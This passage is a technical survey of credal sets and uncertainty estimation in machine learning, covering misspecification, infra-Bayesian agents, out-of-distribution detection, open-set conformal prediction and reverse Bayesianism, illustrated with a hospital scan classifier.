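where the noise has variance x⁴. Below 0.4 there is almost no noise, but the curve swings up and down more than seven times. Above 0.4 the curve is smooth and the noise is large. Only about 18 percent of the inputs fall below 0.4. A good method should therefore attribute the uncertainty on the left mostly to ignorance and the uncertainty on the right mostly to chance.

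In one experiment, each of ten networks in an ensemble predicted a mean and a noise variance for every x. On the left of the input range, regularisation kept the networks from recovering the swings in the true function, so their predictions were clearly wrong. But the networks agreed with one another, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. The estimated noise was high in the same region, although the true noise was close to zero, because error from the networks' bias was counted as noise.

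The ensemble also missed part of the variance. Its members share one dataset, so their disagreement can show only procedural uncertainty. To estimate the rest, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets from the same process and trained ten networks on each. These 200 networks' predictions varied more than the ensemble's. Even ensembles trained on resampled versions of the data, which should capture some data uncertainty, underestimated the total variance.

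The example is simple and seems chosen to show the problem, but the same pattern appeared on a real regression dataset. The comparison with 200 networks is incomplete because it measures variance but not bias, so a method could match it perfectly and still be confidently wrong on the left.

### Which credal sets share the problem

Jiménez and colleagues direct their argument at second-order distributions and say little about credal sets, except that they are more expressive and less established. Whether the argument also applies to credal sets depends on what determines the size of the set.

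This problem applies fully to credal sets built from an ordinary ensemble. In our example the true probability of a malignant growth is 0.7, but no network gives it more than 0.4, so neither the convex hull nor the interval set contains the true probability. Discarding outlying networks can only make this worse. Ensembles trained by robust optimisation allow for some distributional uncertainty, but their members still share a model class and are trained on the same records. A random-set network puts mass on groups of labels where it fails to match its training targets, so a shared error might widen its credal set, but noise would widen it too.

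Sets of priors do better in one respect. A prior is a form of regularisation, because it pulls the estimate towards the imaginary cases. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, a single prior shifts the expected estimate for label k away from its true share p_k by

s × (t_k − p_k) / (N + s).

With 18 scans and two imaginary cases, the shift is a tenth of the difference between the prior share and the true one. The set contains every possible prior share, including the true one, for which the shift is zero. Its width therefore covers the bias from the choice of prior share, but not errors from the small number of patients or from the naive credal classifier's independence assumption.

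For deep networks, using priors that pull the weights in different directions could reveal some of the bias as disagreement among the trained networks. Varying the random seed instead of the prior can't be expected to do this, because every run has the same regularisation.

An exact relative-likelihood set contains every predictor in the class that explains the data well enough, including those that regularised training would avoid. So estimation bias need not exclude the truth, but approximation error still can. In practice, the search for plausible networks uses training with early stopping, which is itself a kind of regularisation. Decalibration multiplies a label's odds by the same factor for every scan, so it can offset an error of that form but not one that affects only some scans. CreWare's sets widen where similar training cases are scarce, even if all networks agree, but they stay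 narrow around an error where data are plentiful.

Conformal credal sets are the exception, because the calibration distances that determine their size include bias as well as variance. These distances give the typical size of the error but not its direction for a new scan, so they are not enough to correct the bias. However, someone must supply label distributions for calibration.

This need for outside information is quite general. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) note that a model's predictions express beliefs based on assumptions and design decisions, and that these beliefs aren't guaranteed in general to match the process that generates the data. Evaluating the predictions requires an external reference, such as a physical sensor or a human expert, which may also be imperfect. Jiménez and colleagues advise developers of safety-critical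 systems to assess bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge, and to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

### Can a larger network remove the error?

A flexible network can still fail to learn the true function, although modern networks are commonly said to be too flexible for misspecification to matter. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. The theorem shows that a good network exists, but not that training will find it. For example, the ensemble did not learn the wavy curve, even though a network can represent it. Jiménez and colleagues accept that approximation error vanishes with a large enough network, but argue that estimation bias remains because learning from a finite dataset is impossible without some regularisation.

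The answer seems right, but it changes the explanation of the error. Unlike approximation error, estimation bias should eventually shrink with more data of the same kind. The ensemble's error on the left is therefore a failure at level 1, the choice of a predictor from an adequate class. The ensemble's disagreement was supposed to reveal ignorance about that choice.

When the model class is too simple, the resulting error can look exactly like chance. Suppose a growth is malignant with probability 0.9 if it is large and smooth or small and rough, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, and that all four combinations are equally common. A logistic regression with one term for size and one for edge can do no better than predict 0.5 for every growth. With enough data, every such model will predict 0.5, so a credal set built from them shrinks to a single point, just like the set for a fair coin.

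Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, give a measure of this effect. They imagine outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions and ask how surprising these would be under the true distribution. For the best predictor in the class, q*, and the true distribution p, the average surprise exceeds what it would be for outcomes drawn from p by

KL(q*‖p) + [H(q*) − H(p)],

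averaged over inputs. They call this the approximation gap. The divergence measures how far the best available model is from reality. The difference in entropies, called the uncertainty gap, shows whether that model is more or less uncertain than reality. In our example the divergence is 0.74 bits and the uncertainty gap is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, which a user would wrongly attribute to chance.

A non-zero uncertainty gap provably implies misspecification, but a zero gap does not rule it out. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.3 to an event whose true probability is 0.7 has the right entropy even though its prediction is wrong. In experiments where the true boundary between two classes was curved, the gap persisted for logistic regression as the data grew, and for networks with one or two hidden units even with 20,000 examples. Wider networks removed it. With only 200 examples,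 however, the widest networks became overconfident and moved away from the truth again, so capacity has to match the available data.

Alamri and colleagues could calculate these quantities because they knew the true distribution. Their result suggests that part of the apparent noise may come from the limits of the model class, but a hospital can't test this directly because it doesn't know the true distribution. It can instead try a richer model class and see whether the apparent noise decreases on held-out cases.

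### Sets of data sources

The credal sets discussed so far contain predictions for a given scan. A credal set can also contain data-generating processes, such as the mixes of scans and diagnoses at different hospitals. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) start from several training sets, each drawn from its own unknown distribution over pairs of input and label. They build a credal set of such distributions and assume that the distribution at a new hospital lies inside it.

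One way to build a credal set is to fit a distribution to each hospital's data and then allow a fraction ε of the cases to come from any distribution. With ε at 0.1, a fitted benign share of 0.6 becomes an interval from 0.54 to 0.64. The credal set is the convex hull of the resulting sets for all the hospitals. The modeller has to choose ε and the form of the fitted distributions.

A second construction takes lower probabilities from observed frequencies, and one of the paper's examples shows how easily the central assumption can fail. Restated as diagnoses, the example has one hospital with three benign growths, three malignant growths and three infections, and another with six malignant growths and two infections. For each label, the method takes the smallest nonzero frequency, so as not to discard a label found at only one hospital. This gives lower probabilities of 1/3 for benign growths,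 1/3 for malignant growths and 1/4 for infections. Every distribution in the set must then give benign growths at least 1/3, which excludes the second hospital's frequencies because it had no benign growths. If the new hospital resembled the second, the assumption would be false.

The simplest guarantee extends a classical one that Cuzzolin (2024) derives step by step in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*. Suppose there are M models, one of which never errs, and the hospital picks a model that makes no mistakes on n independent labelled scans. Call a model bad if its true error rate is above e.

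1. A bad model classifies all n scans correctly with probability at most (1 − e)^n, which is no more than exp(−en).
2. The probability that at least one bad model does so is therefore at most M × exp(−en).
3. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for e shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's error rate is at most (log M + log(1/δ)) / n.

With 1,000 models, 1,000 scans and δ at 0.05, the bound is about 1 percent.

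The credal version can replace M with a smaller number, the count of models that err under at least one of the set's extreme distributions. The other models can be ignored because every distribution in the set is a mixture of the extremes, so a model that errs under any member must err under at least one extreme. If 200 of the 1,000 models do, the bound falls from 0.99 to 0.83 percent. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that the classical bound holds for every distribution and needs no credal set. Using a credal set therefore gives a somewhat tighter bound, but the set takes effort to build and may exclude the truth.

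This bound also requires the n labelled scans to come from the hospital where the model will be used. For a different hospital in the credal set, the bound grows by the set's diameter, which is the largest total variation distance between any two members. If the diameter is 0.3, the bound rises from about 1 percent to about 31 percent.

Requiring that some model never errs is stronger than requiring the class to contain the truth, since it rules out noise. Caprio and colleagues drop this requirement in another theorem, which limits only how much worse the chosen model is than the best in the class. With the same numbers, the easily computed form of that limit is 14.6 percentage points. The theorem does not limit the best model's error, so the chosen model may still be poor if the whole class is. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only when the loss is the share of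 wrong answers, and that they assume the credal set contains the true distribution. Their experiments used synthetic data.

Cuzzolin tries to bound a model's worst error over the credal set when its training data come from one distribution in the set, which is closer to what a hospital would want. The classical proof fails if a perfect model exists only for some distributions in the set, because the training data may come from one for which every model makes mistakes. He suggests assuming either that the training data come from a distribution with a perfect model, or that each distribution in the set has its own. Neither assumption seems sufficient, since a model can be perfect at the training hospital and bad at another. He presents the result as a sketch and leaves the full bound to future work.

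### When more evidence widens the set

The assumption that a new source lies inside the set can at least be tested. In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025) use part of the data to find the mixture of known sources closest to the new one, then use the rest to test whether the new source differs from that mixture. A hospital could do this with a modest number of its own cases. Passing the test does not prove that the source lies inside the set, because the test may miss a difference when the sample is small.

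They also point out that a credal set formed as the convex hull of several sources can never narrow as sources are added, although epistemic uncertainty is supposed to fall as evidence accumulates. Suppose three hospitals report benign shares of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, so the set runs from 0.55 to 0.65. A fourth hospital with a share of 0.62 would leave the set unchanged, and one with a share of 0.30 would stretch it to run from 0.30 to 0.65. Unlike in dilation, the set widens because it gains new members.

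Whether this is a fault depends on the question. If we want to predict the benign share at a fifth hospital, learning that hospitals differ more than we thought is a good reason for a wider interval. But in an example from Chau and colleagues, a scientist uses data from several German hospitals to study insulin levels in the whole population. We can normally estimate a national average better from a hundred hospitals than from three, yet the hull of a hundred will usually be wider, because it depends on the range of the sources and not on how many of them agree.

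Two recommended checks are to look for outlying distributions and to consider whether to exclude a source with very few cases. Both are reasonable if the outlier reflects bad records. If it reflects a real difference between hospitals, removing it also removes the protection the credal set was meant to provide.

### Hypotheses that are sets of environments

Infra-Bayesianism applies credal sets to agents that learn by acting. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed it as part of Kosoy's research on AI alignment. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the true distribution need not be in the agent's model class. It therefore does not require realizability, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as the true environment having at least some probability in the prior. An agent that is part of the world it tries to predict can hardly satisfy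 this assumption, because a full model of the world would have to include the agent itself.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of environments instead of a single one. It might specify that a treatment cures at least 40 percent of patients, without specifying how the rate varies from month to month. The true environment doesn't need its own hypothesis, as long as some hypothesis includes it. The agent chooses its policy by the maximin rule, which maximizes the worst-case expected reward. A hypothesis that allows every environment is sure to include the true one, but the reward it guarantees is usually too low to be useful, so a useful hypothesis must also rule out many environments.

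Choosing by the worst case can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose there are two possible environments, and in both a test is positive with probability one half. After a negative result, the agent receives a reward of 0 in environment 1 and 10 in environment 2. After a positive result, it must choose between action X, which gives 6 in environment 1 and 2 in environment 2, and action Y, which gives 3 in both. Before the test, planning to choose X guarantees an expected reward of 3, and planning to choose Y guarantees only 1.5. But if the test is positive and the agent conditions each environment on that result, X guarantees 2 and Y guarantees 3, so the agent switches to Y.

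The infra-Bayesian update prevents the switch by keeping account of what the agent would have received if the test had been negative. Each member of the set is a scaled probability distribution together with an added constant, and gives a reward f the value

λ × E[f] + b.

After the positive result, λ is one half for both environments, while b is 0 for environment 1 and 5 for environment 2. X then has a value of 3 in environment 1 and 6 in environment 2, while Y has values of 1.5 and 6.5. X is still the better choice in the worst case, with a value of 3 compared with 1.5 for Y. An ordinary credal set has no such constants. If there is only one environment, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

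The guarantees depend on what the designer specifies. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes, and an adversary may choose any distribution from that set in each round. For certain families of hypotheses, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves an upper bound on its regret, which is the shortfall from the best reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets. The designer has to supply the arms, the possible outcomes and a class of hypotheses that includes the correct assignment of credal sets to arms. This is still a realizability assumption, but it concerns credal sets rather than single distributions, so the agent need not know how the adversary behaves.

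Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, arm 1 paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change in any way from round to round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would choose arm 2 even if arm 1 kept paying more, because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, so some chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues note that a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2, so the test shows a dependence on the prior more than a failure of Bayesian methods.

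In another test, the agent chose between two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent started with a fixed probability. Regret here is how much less the agent earns than someone who knows which world they are in and follows the best policy for it.

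| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution led to high regret. Choosing the arm with the lower reward in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices. The truth was inside the model class in this test, because both kinds of agent had safe and risky worlds among their hypotheses. The test shows that doing without a prior protects against having a bad prior, which is a level 1 problem.

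Environments that react to an agent's policy come closer to level 2, since ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds only to actions. Aryal and colleagues use Newcomb's problem, in which an open box always contains 1 and a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take just that box. Taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box. But its designers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

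So far the agent handles only problems with a few outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and no changing state. Its regret bounds still grow linearly with the number of rounds, so they do not guarantee that its average regret will fall to zero with experience.

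## Detecting inputs from classes the model was never given

A scan of the unlisted disease D is a level 3 problem for the classifier, because the right answer isn't in its label set. Most classifiers implicitly make what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption, that no classes exist besides those in the training data. Under the open-set assumption, other classes exist and may turn up in use, and a good model should recognise their members as unknown. A credal set over A, B and C can't include D, but it might grow when the classifier is given a scan of D.

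### The foreign-image test

Wang and colleagues note that there are no true values of epistemic uncertainty to check a model's estimates against, so researchers usually test out-of-distribution detection instead. They train a classifier on one dataset, then show it new images from that dataset mixed with images from another. A good method should assign higher epistemic uncertainty to the images from the other dataset. Hofman and colleagues reason that an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the clearest case of ignorance.

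The usual measure of success is again AUROC, the chance that a random foreign image gets a higher score than a random home image. Suppose three home images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three foreign images score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. There are nine pairs of one foreign and one home image, and the foreign image scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Researchers distinguish near tests, where the foreign images resemble the home images, from far tests, where they look different. A scan of D is a near test because it comes from the same machine and shows the same body part. The table gives results from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (October 2026), with CIFAR-10 as the home dataset and the entropy difference as the score. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are near tests, and the other two are far tests.

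| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | House numbers | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreWare | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| Robust ensemble | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.920 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.872 |
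| Decalibration | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.871 |

CreWare, which bases the size of its sets on the training data near each input, did best on all four tests. The four methods that train an ensemble of ordinary networks scored almost the same, so it made little difference how they turned their networks into a set. Wang and colleagues found that the robust ensemble led the wrapper by about one point with 20 networks, but that lead did not reappear here with ten. Decalibration did worst on three of the four tests, as one might expect, since its sets depend on the image only through one network's prediction. When the researchers replaced the entropy difference with the average width of the intervals, Decalibration's score on CIFAR-100 rose to 0.879 and CreWare's fell to 0.926.

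Credal sets and second-order distributions were both among the best methods for detecting very different images in the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. This fits the mixed results of the direct comparison by Wang and colleagues.

### What 0.931 means for one image

An AUROC of 0.931 describes how well the classifier ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones, not the probability that it recognises an unfamiliar image. A hospital has to choose a threshold above which a scan goes to a specialist. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, criticise AUROC for combining all possible thresholds, which no working system does. They also find that as a classifier rejects more unknown images, its accuracy falls far more on some known classes than on others.

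For a rough estimate of the error rates, suppose that the scores of home and foreign images follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 5 percent of home images then catches about 67 percent of foreign ones at an AUROC of 0.931, and about 47 percent at the credal Bayesian networks' 0.867. If one scan in 100 shows an unlisted disease, the better method flags 562 out of 10,000 scans, of which 67 show an unlisted disease and 495 do not. It misses the other 33 patients with an unlisted disease.

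The figure is also an average over foreign classes, some of which may be much harder to detect than others. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes. If ten of them had an AUROC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing, and the other 90 had 0.973, the average would still be 0.931. A hospital worried about one disease can't tell from the average whether that disease would be hard to detect.

### Which label fits, and whether any does

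Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels fits an input, but detecting a new class requires knowing whether any of them fits. A network trained on cars and trucks needs to learn only the features that separate the two. If a dog shares some of these features with trucks, the network may confidently label it a truck. Li and colleagues argue that a better detection score or a larger network would not fix this, because nothing in the training task requires the network to learn what makes a dog different.

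The two kinds of doubt can come apart in either direction. An ordinary home image may be hard to label, and a foreign image may be easy to label wrongly. Li and colleagues demonstrate both:

- They trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. Its confidence that the dogs were trucks covered the same range as its confidence about real trucks, so no threshold on confidence could separate them.
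- For networks trained on ImageNet, uncertainty scores did about as well as guessing at detecting photographs of striped textures.
- Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly have more than one label. Networks are uncertain about these home images for good reason. When the home images were all of this kind, the AUROC against foreign images was only around 0.6.

They also tested 14 large image models against three foreign datasets. For each model, they set a threshold on the top label's probability so that 95 percent of home images passed. On average, 66.5 percent of the foreign images also passed. In a similar test with a language model, about 95 percent of foreign sentence pairs passed. This result is weaker evidence because those pairs came from a dataset with the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confidence may often have been justified.

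Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes show the same overlap for a dropout network trained on handwritten digits. The network assigns high uncertainty to some digits and very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing.

Li and colleagues did not use credal sets in their experiments. Several networks could disagree about the dog even if each is confident. But if they all learn the same few differences between cars and trucks, they will probably agree, and the credal set will be small.

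The October 2026 paper gives more direct evidence about credal sets, from a test that used blood cell images as the home dataset. The credal wrapper scored 0.773 against microscope images of tissue but only 0.025 against breast ultrasounds. The second score means that in 97.5 percent of pairs of a blood cell and an ultrasound, the wrapper was more uncertain about the blood cell, even though the ultrasound has no correct label among the blood cell types. The credal Bayesian networks scored 0.001 on the same test. Someone who knew that ultrasounds were coming could reverse the ranking and detect them almost perfectly, but would then detect the tissue images poorly. CreWare scored 0.906 on the tissue images and 0.983 on the ultrasounds.

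### When more data makes detection worse

Low epistemic uncertainty doesn't show that an image comes from the training distribution. Many researchers regard epistemic uncertainty as the right quantity for detection because it should be high wherever data are lacking, but Li and colleagues challenge this with a thought experiment. Given unlimited training data from one distribution, a Bayesian model would become certain of its parameters, and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish for every input, including images from outside that distribution.

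Li and colleagues tested this on a network that already had useful image features. They trained only a new Bayesian last layer, with an approximate posterior over its weights, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the number of training images grew, the posterior narrowed and the model got worse at detecting images from other classes, until its performance was close to that of a model with no posterior. They extend the conclusion to ensembles by argument rather than by experiment.

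The thought experiment assumes that enough home data determine the model's parameters. This is reasonable for a single layer on fixed features, but not for a whole network, whose exact relative-likelihood set would stay wide for foreign images. But the few networks that practical methods find may still make similar predictions for those images.

The argument applies directly to simpler credal sets. In the imprecise Dirichlet model without features, each label's interval for the next patient narrows as cases accumulate, by the same amount whether or not that patient has D. The model has learned how common A, B and C are among the recorded patients, and these records contain no information about D.

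### Comparing the input with the training data

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* acknowledges the criticism without claiming to resolve it. It replies that CreWare explicitly compares each input with the training data, unlike sets that come from disagreement among networks. The blood cell results suggest that this comparison can make a large difference.

The reply also answers part of the argument about unlimited data. CreWare sets its kernel's reach from the typical distance between neighbouring training images, which shrinks as the dataset grows. An image whose embedding is far from all the others should therefore get even less evidence from a larger dataset.

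But the comparison depends on the quality of the network's embeddings. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95 percent of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. A score based on distance from the training classes reached an AUROC of only 0.537. CreWare would have the same difficulty with these dogs, because it would count the cats as nearby evidence.

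To estimate how much of the problem lies in the embeddings, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate home from foreign images, using examples of both. Even with the foreign examples, which a real detector would not have, the classifier's AUROC against a set of similar foreign images was below 0.95 for the largest model they tested. They call the gap between this score and a perfect 1 irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

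Overlap depends heavily on how the network learned its embeddings. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) took pretrained networks, trained only a new last layer on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and tried to detect the other four. The table gives AUROC for two scores based on distance from the training images and two based on the classifier's outputs.

| Score | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
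|---|---|---|
| Distance to the five nearest training images | 0.526 | 0.880 |
| Distance to the nearest class, adjusted for its spread | 0.481 | 0.877 |
| Probability of the top label | 0.601 | 0.845 |
| Energy, a score that combines all the outputs | 0.646 | 0.875 |

With embeddings from ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, comparing an image with the training data was no better than guessing and worse than using the classifier's own uncertainty. With CLIP embeddings, the same comparison worked well. The comparison can therefore be the worst source of information or the best, depending on the embeddings. Even with CLIP, a threshold on distance to the nearest training images that rejected 95 percent of unknown images also rejected 38 percent of known ones.

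CLIP was trained on a large collection of captioned pictures that very likely included frogs and ships, two of the four withheld classes. Its embeddings therefore probably represented these classes even though the last layer lacked them. This can't fully explain the success, since ImageNet also contains frogs and ships. Still, a hospital should not expect the same success with a disease that was also absent from the images used to train its embeddings.

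The CIFAR-10 results for CreWare also leave open how much the credal set contributes. All the methods in that comparison were credal, so it does not show whether CreWare detects foreign images better than distance from the training data alone would. Replacing the 45,000 training embeddings with as few as 1,000 cluster centres hardly changed the AUROC, so approximate distance seems to be enough for most of the result.

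### Training an "anything else" class

One could instead give the classifier an extra output for everything outside its label set. In the scan example, the fourth output would mean "none of A, B or C", and a credal set could assign it a lower and an upper probability. Someone would have to choose the training examples that the network needs for this output.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-100. They trained a network on two ordinary classes, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then tested it on the remaining classes, all of which belonged in the extra class. The network did well on bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. It had apparently learned to use the extra class for things similar to the examples, rather than for everything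 other than keyboards and porcupines.

A large and varied collection of examples would surely do better than two example classes, but it can contain only what somebody thought to include or happened to gather. Li and colleagues conclude that the examples must represent the inputs that will turn up in use, which is often unrealistic. In driving, for instance, each new hazard may be different from the last. For the hospital, the hardest case is a disease whose scans look more like those of malignant tumours than like any in the collection.

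Designers can also train on examples from outside the known classes without adding an output for them. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known labels when it is shown such an example. In tests by Li and colleagues, where CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes, it improved detection of images from most other datasets but not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on images of known classes that were blurred, noisy or from another source. A hospital's classifier trained this way can therefore fail on images of known classes after the hospital changes its scanner.

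OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, adds an "unknown" class without training on examples from outside the known classes. It finds the centre of each known class in the network's embeddings and models how far training images usually lie from it. If a new image is unusually far away, OpenMax moves some of the known classes' probability to the unknown class. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that it performs worse than some simple baselines in large tests. Because OpenMax relies on distance, it too has trouble with overlapping embeddings.

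### Counting the labels seen once

Another approach estimates how often new labels appear, without needing examples of them. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary conformal prediction, which produces lists of labels and guarantees how often they contain the correct one. That guarantee assumes that every possible label has already appeared in the data. If half of all new cases have a previously unrecorded label, a list of recorded labels can contain the correct one at most half the time.

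Their remedy builds on an estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953, drawing on work by Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. Suppose a hospital has 999 patient records with free-text diagnoses, and 80 of these diagnoses occur only once. The estimated chance that the next patient has a new diagnosis is 80/999, or about 8 percent.

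Xie and colleagues turn this into a test with an exact guarantee. They assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n old cases and the new one is equally likely.

1. The new label is unseen exactly when it occurs only once among all n + 1 cases. If S labels occur once among these cases, the chance that the last case has one of them is S/(n + 1).
2. When the new label is unseen, S is one more than M₁, the number of labels that occur once among the old cases. The test therefore computes ψ = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1), which needs only the old labels.
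3. If we declare the new label "already seen" whenever ψ is at most some number u, the probability that the label is unseen and we declare it seen is at most u.

The list of possible labels can include a "joker", a symbol that stands for every unseen label, with a rule for when to use it. For a 90 percent guarantee, the hospital could allow a 5 percent error for wrongly leaving out the joker and a 5 percent error for leaving out the correct recorded diagnosis. If 80 diagnoses occur once, ψ is 81/1000, or 0.081. This is above 0.05, so the joker goes on every patient's list. If only 40 occur once, ψ is 0.041, so the joker goes on no patient's list.

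The method also uses scans to distinguish between patients. It trains a model on patients whose diagnosis occurs at least twice, then scores how closely any scan resembles theirs. M₁ in the formula becomes the number of patients with a once-only diagnosis who score at least as high as the new patient. If 30 of the 80 do, ψ is 0.031 and the method removes the joker from the list, but if 70 do, ψ is 0.071 and the joker stays. When new labels are very common, a further test can remove all the recorded diagnoses and leave only the joker.

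The list is guaranteed to contain the right label, or the joker if that label is unseen, with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee requires no assumption about the number of possible labels or the quality of the classifier. A poor classifier makes the lists longer, and poor features make more of them include the joker.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 2,000 recorded cases and a 90 percent target, varying the chance of a new label from about 0.6 to 43 percent. Ordinary conformal prediction fell further below the target as new labels became more common, while the new method met it throughout. They then tested both methods on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with an 80 percent target. The ordinary method fell short when there were few recorded photographs, because many test faces belonged to people with no photograph on record. The new method met the target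 and used the joker less often as the number of recorded photographs grew. The version that performed best adjusts the error allowances to the data, and its guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. The version with an exact guarantee gave longer lists.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds on average over cases. In the simulations with the fewest new labels, the method never used the joker and so missed every unseen label. It still met its overall target, because those labels made up less than 1 percent of cases.

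The exchangeability assumption excludes a disease that begins to spread after the hospital collected its records. The method also depends on the records giving unusual cases their own labels. If the form offers only benign, malignant and infection, then normally no label will occur just once among 10,000 patients, and ψ will be 1/10,001 however many of those patients had D.

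## Adding a missing outcome, and whether a credal set can express unawareness

Suppose doctors at the hospital recognise disease D and want to add it to the classifier's label set. They have too few confirmed cases to retrain the network well, but patients keep arriving. Every distribution in the credal set divides all the probability among benign growths (A), malignant growths (B) and infections (C), so D starts at zero. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) explains that Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, whatever the evidence. Using a set of distributions doesn't help, because the interval for D stays at [0, 0]. The doctors have to move some probability from the old labels to D, and they need a rule for how much to take from each.

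### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed such a rule in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. When ordinary Bayesian learning rules out one label, the remaining labels keep their ratios to one another. Reverse Bayesianism requires the same when someone adds a label. If P is the old distribution and P⁺ the new one, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

for any two incompatible basic possibilities that had positive probability. Steele and Stefánsson explain why the rule has to leave out negations. If "benign" and "not benign" also had to keep their ratio, neither probability could change, and there would be no room for a new label.

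If D gets probability d, the rule multiplies the probability of every old label by 1 − d. We can apply this to each member of the credal set. With d at 0.05, our three predictions become:

| Old prediction (A, B, C) | New prediction (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.665, 0.19, 0.095, 0.05) |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.475, 0.38, 0.095, 0.05) |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.57, 0.095, 0.285, 0.05) |

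The rule doesn't say what d should be. A single distribution requires one value, but a credal set can include a range. If d runs from 0 to 0.05, the interval for A becomes [0.475, 0.7] and the one for D is [0, 0.05]. If a later test rules out D, the doctors get the old credal set back. The imprecise Dirichlet model also recovers its old credal set when a label is added and then ruled out, whereas adding a label under the uniform prior we compared it with changes the ratio of A to B slightly, from 1.90 to 1.92.

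The argument for the rule is that D's existence seems irrelevant to whether a patient without D has a benign or a malignant growth. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, finds it unclear why anyone should keep the old ratios after learning that the list of outcomes behind them was incomplete. He also shows that a small doubt about the prior can lead an agent to violate the rule. Suppose an agent has 90 percent confidence in one prior and 10 percent in another, and always acts on the most likely one. Reverse Bayesianism allows many ways to extend each prior to the new possibilities. If the favoured prior splits into ten versions with 9 percent each and the other has one version with 10 percent, the agent switches to the prior that seemed less credible. A credal set avoids the switch because it keeps every version of both priors, but it loses the information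 that one prior was nine times as credible as the other.

A person may also need a set of priors only after discovering the missing outcome. *Ambiguity under growing awareness* (Dominiak and Tserenjigmid, 2022) starts with someone who has a single prior and connects that person's growing awareness with the maximin rule over a set of priors.

### When the ratios should change

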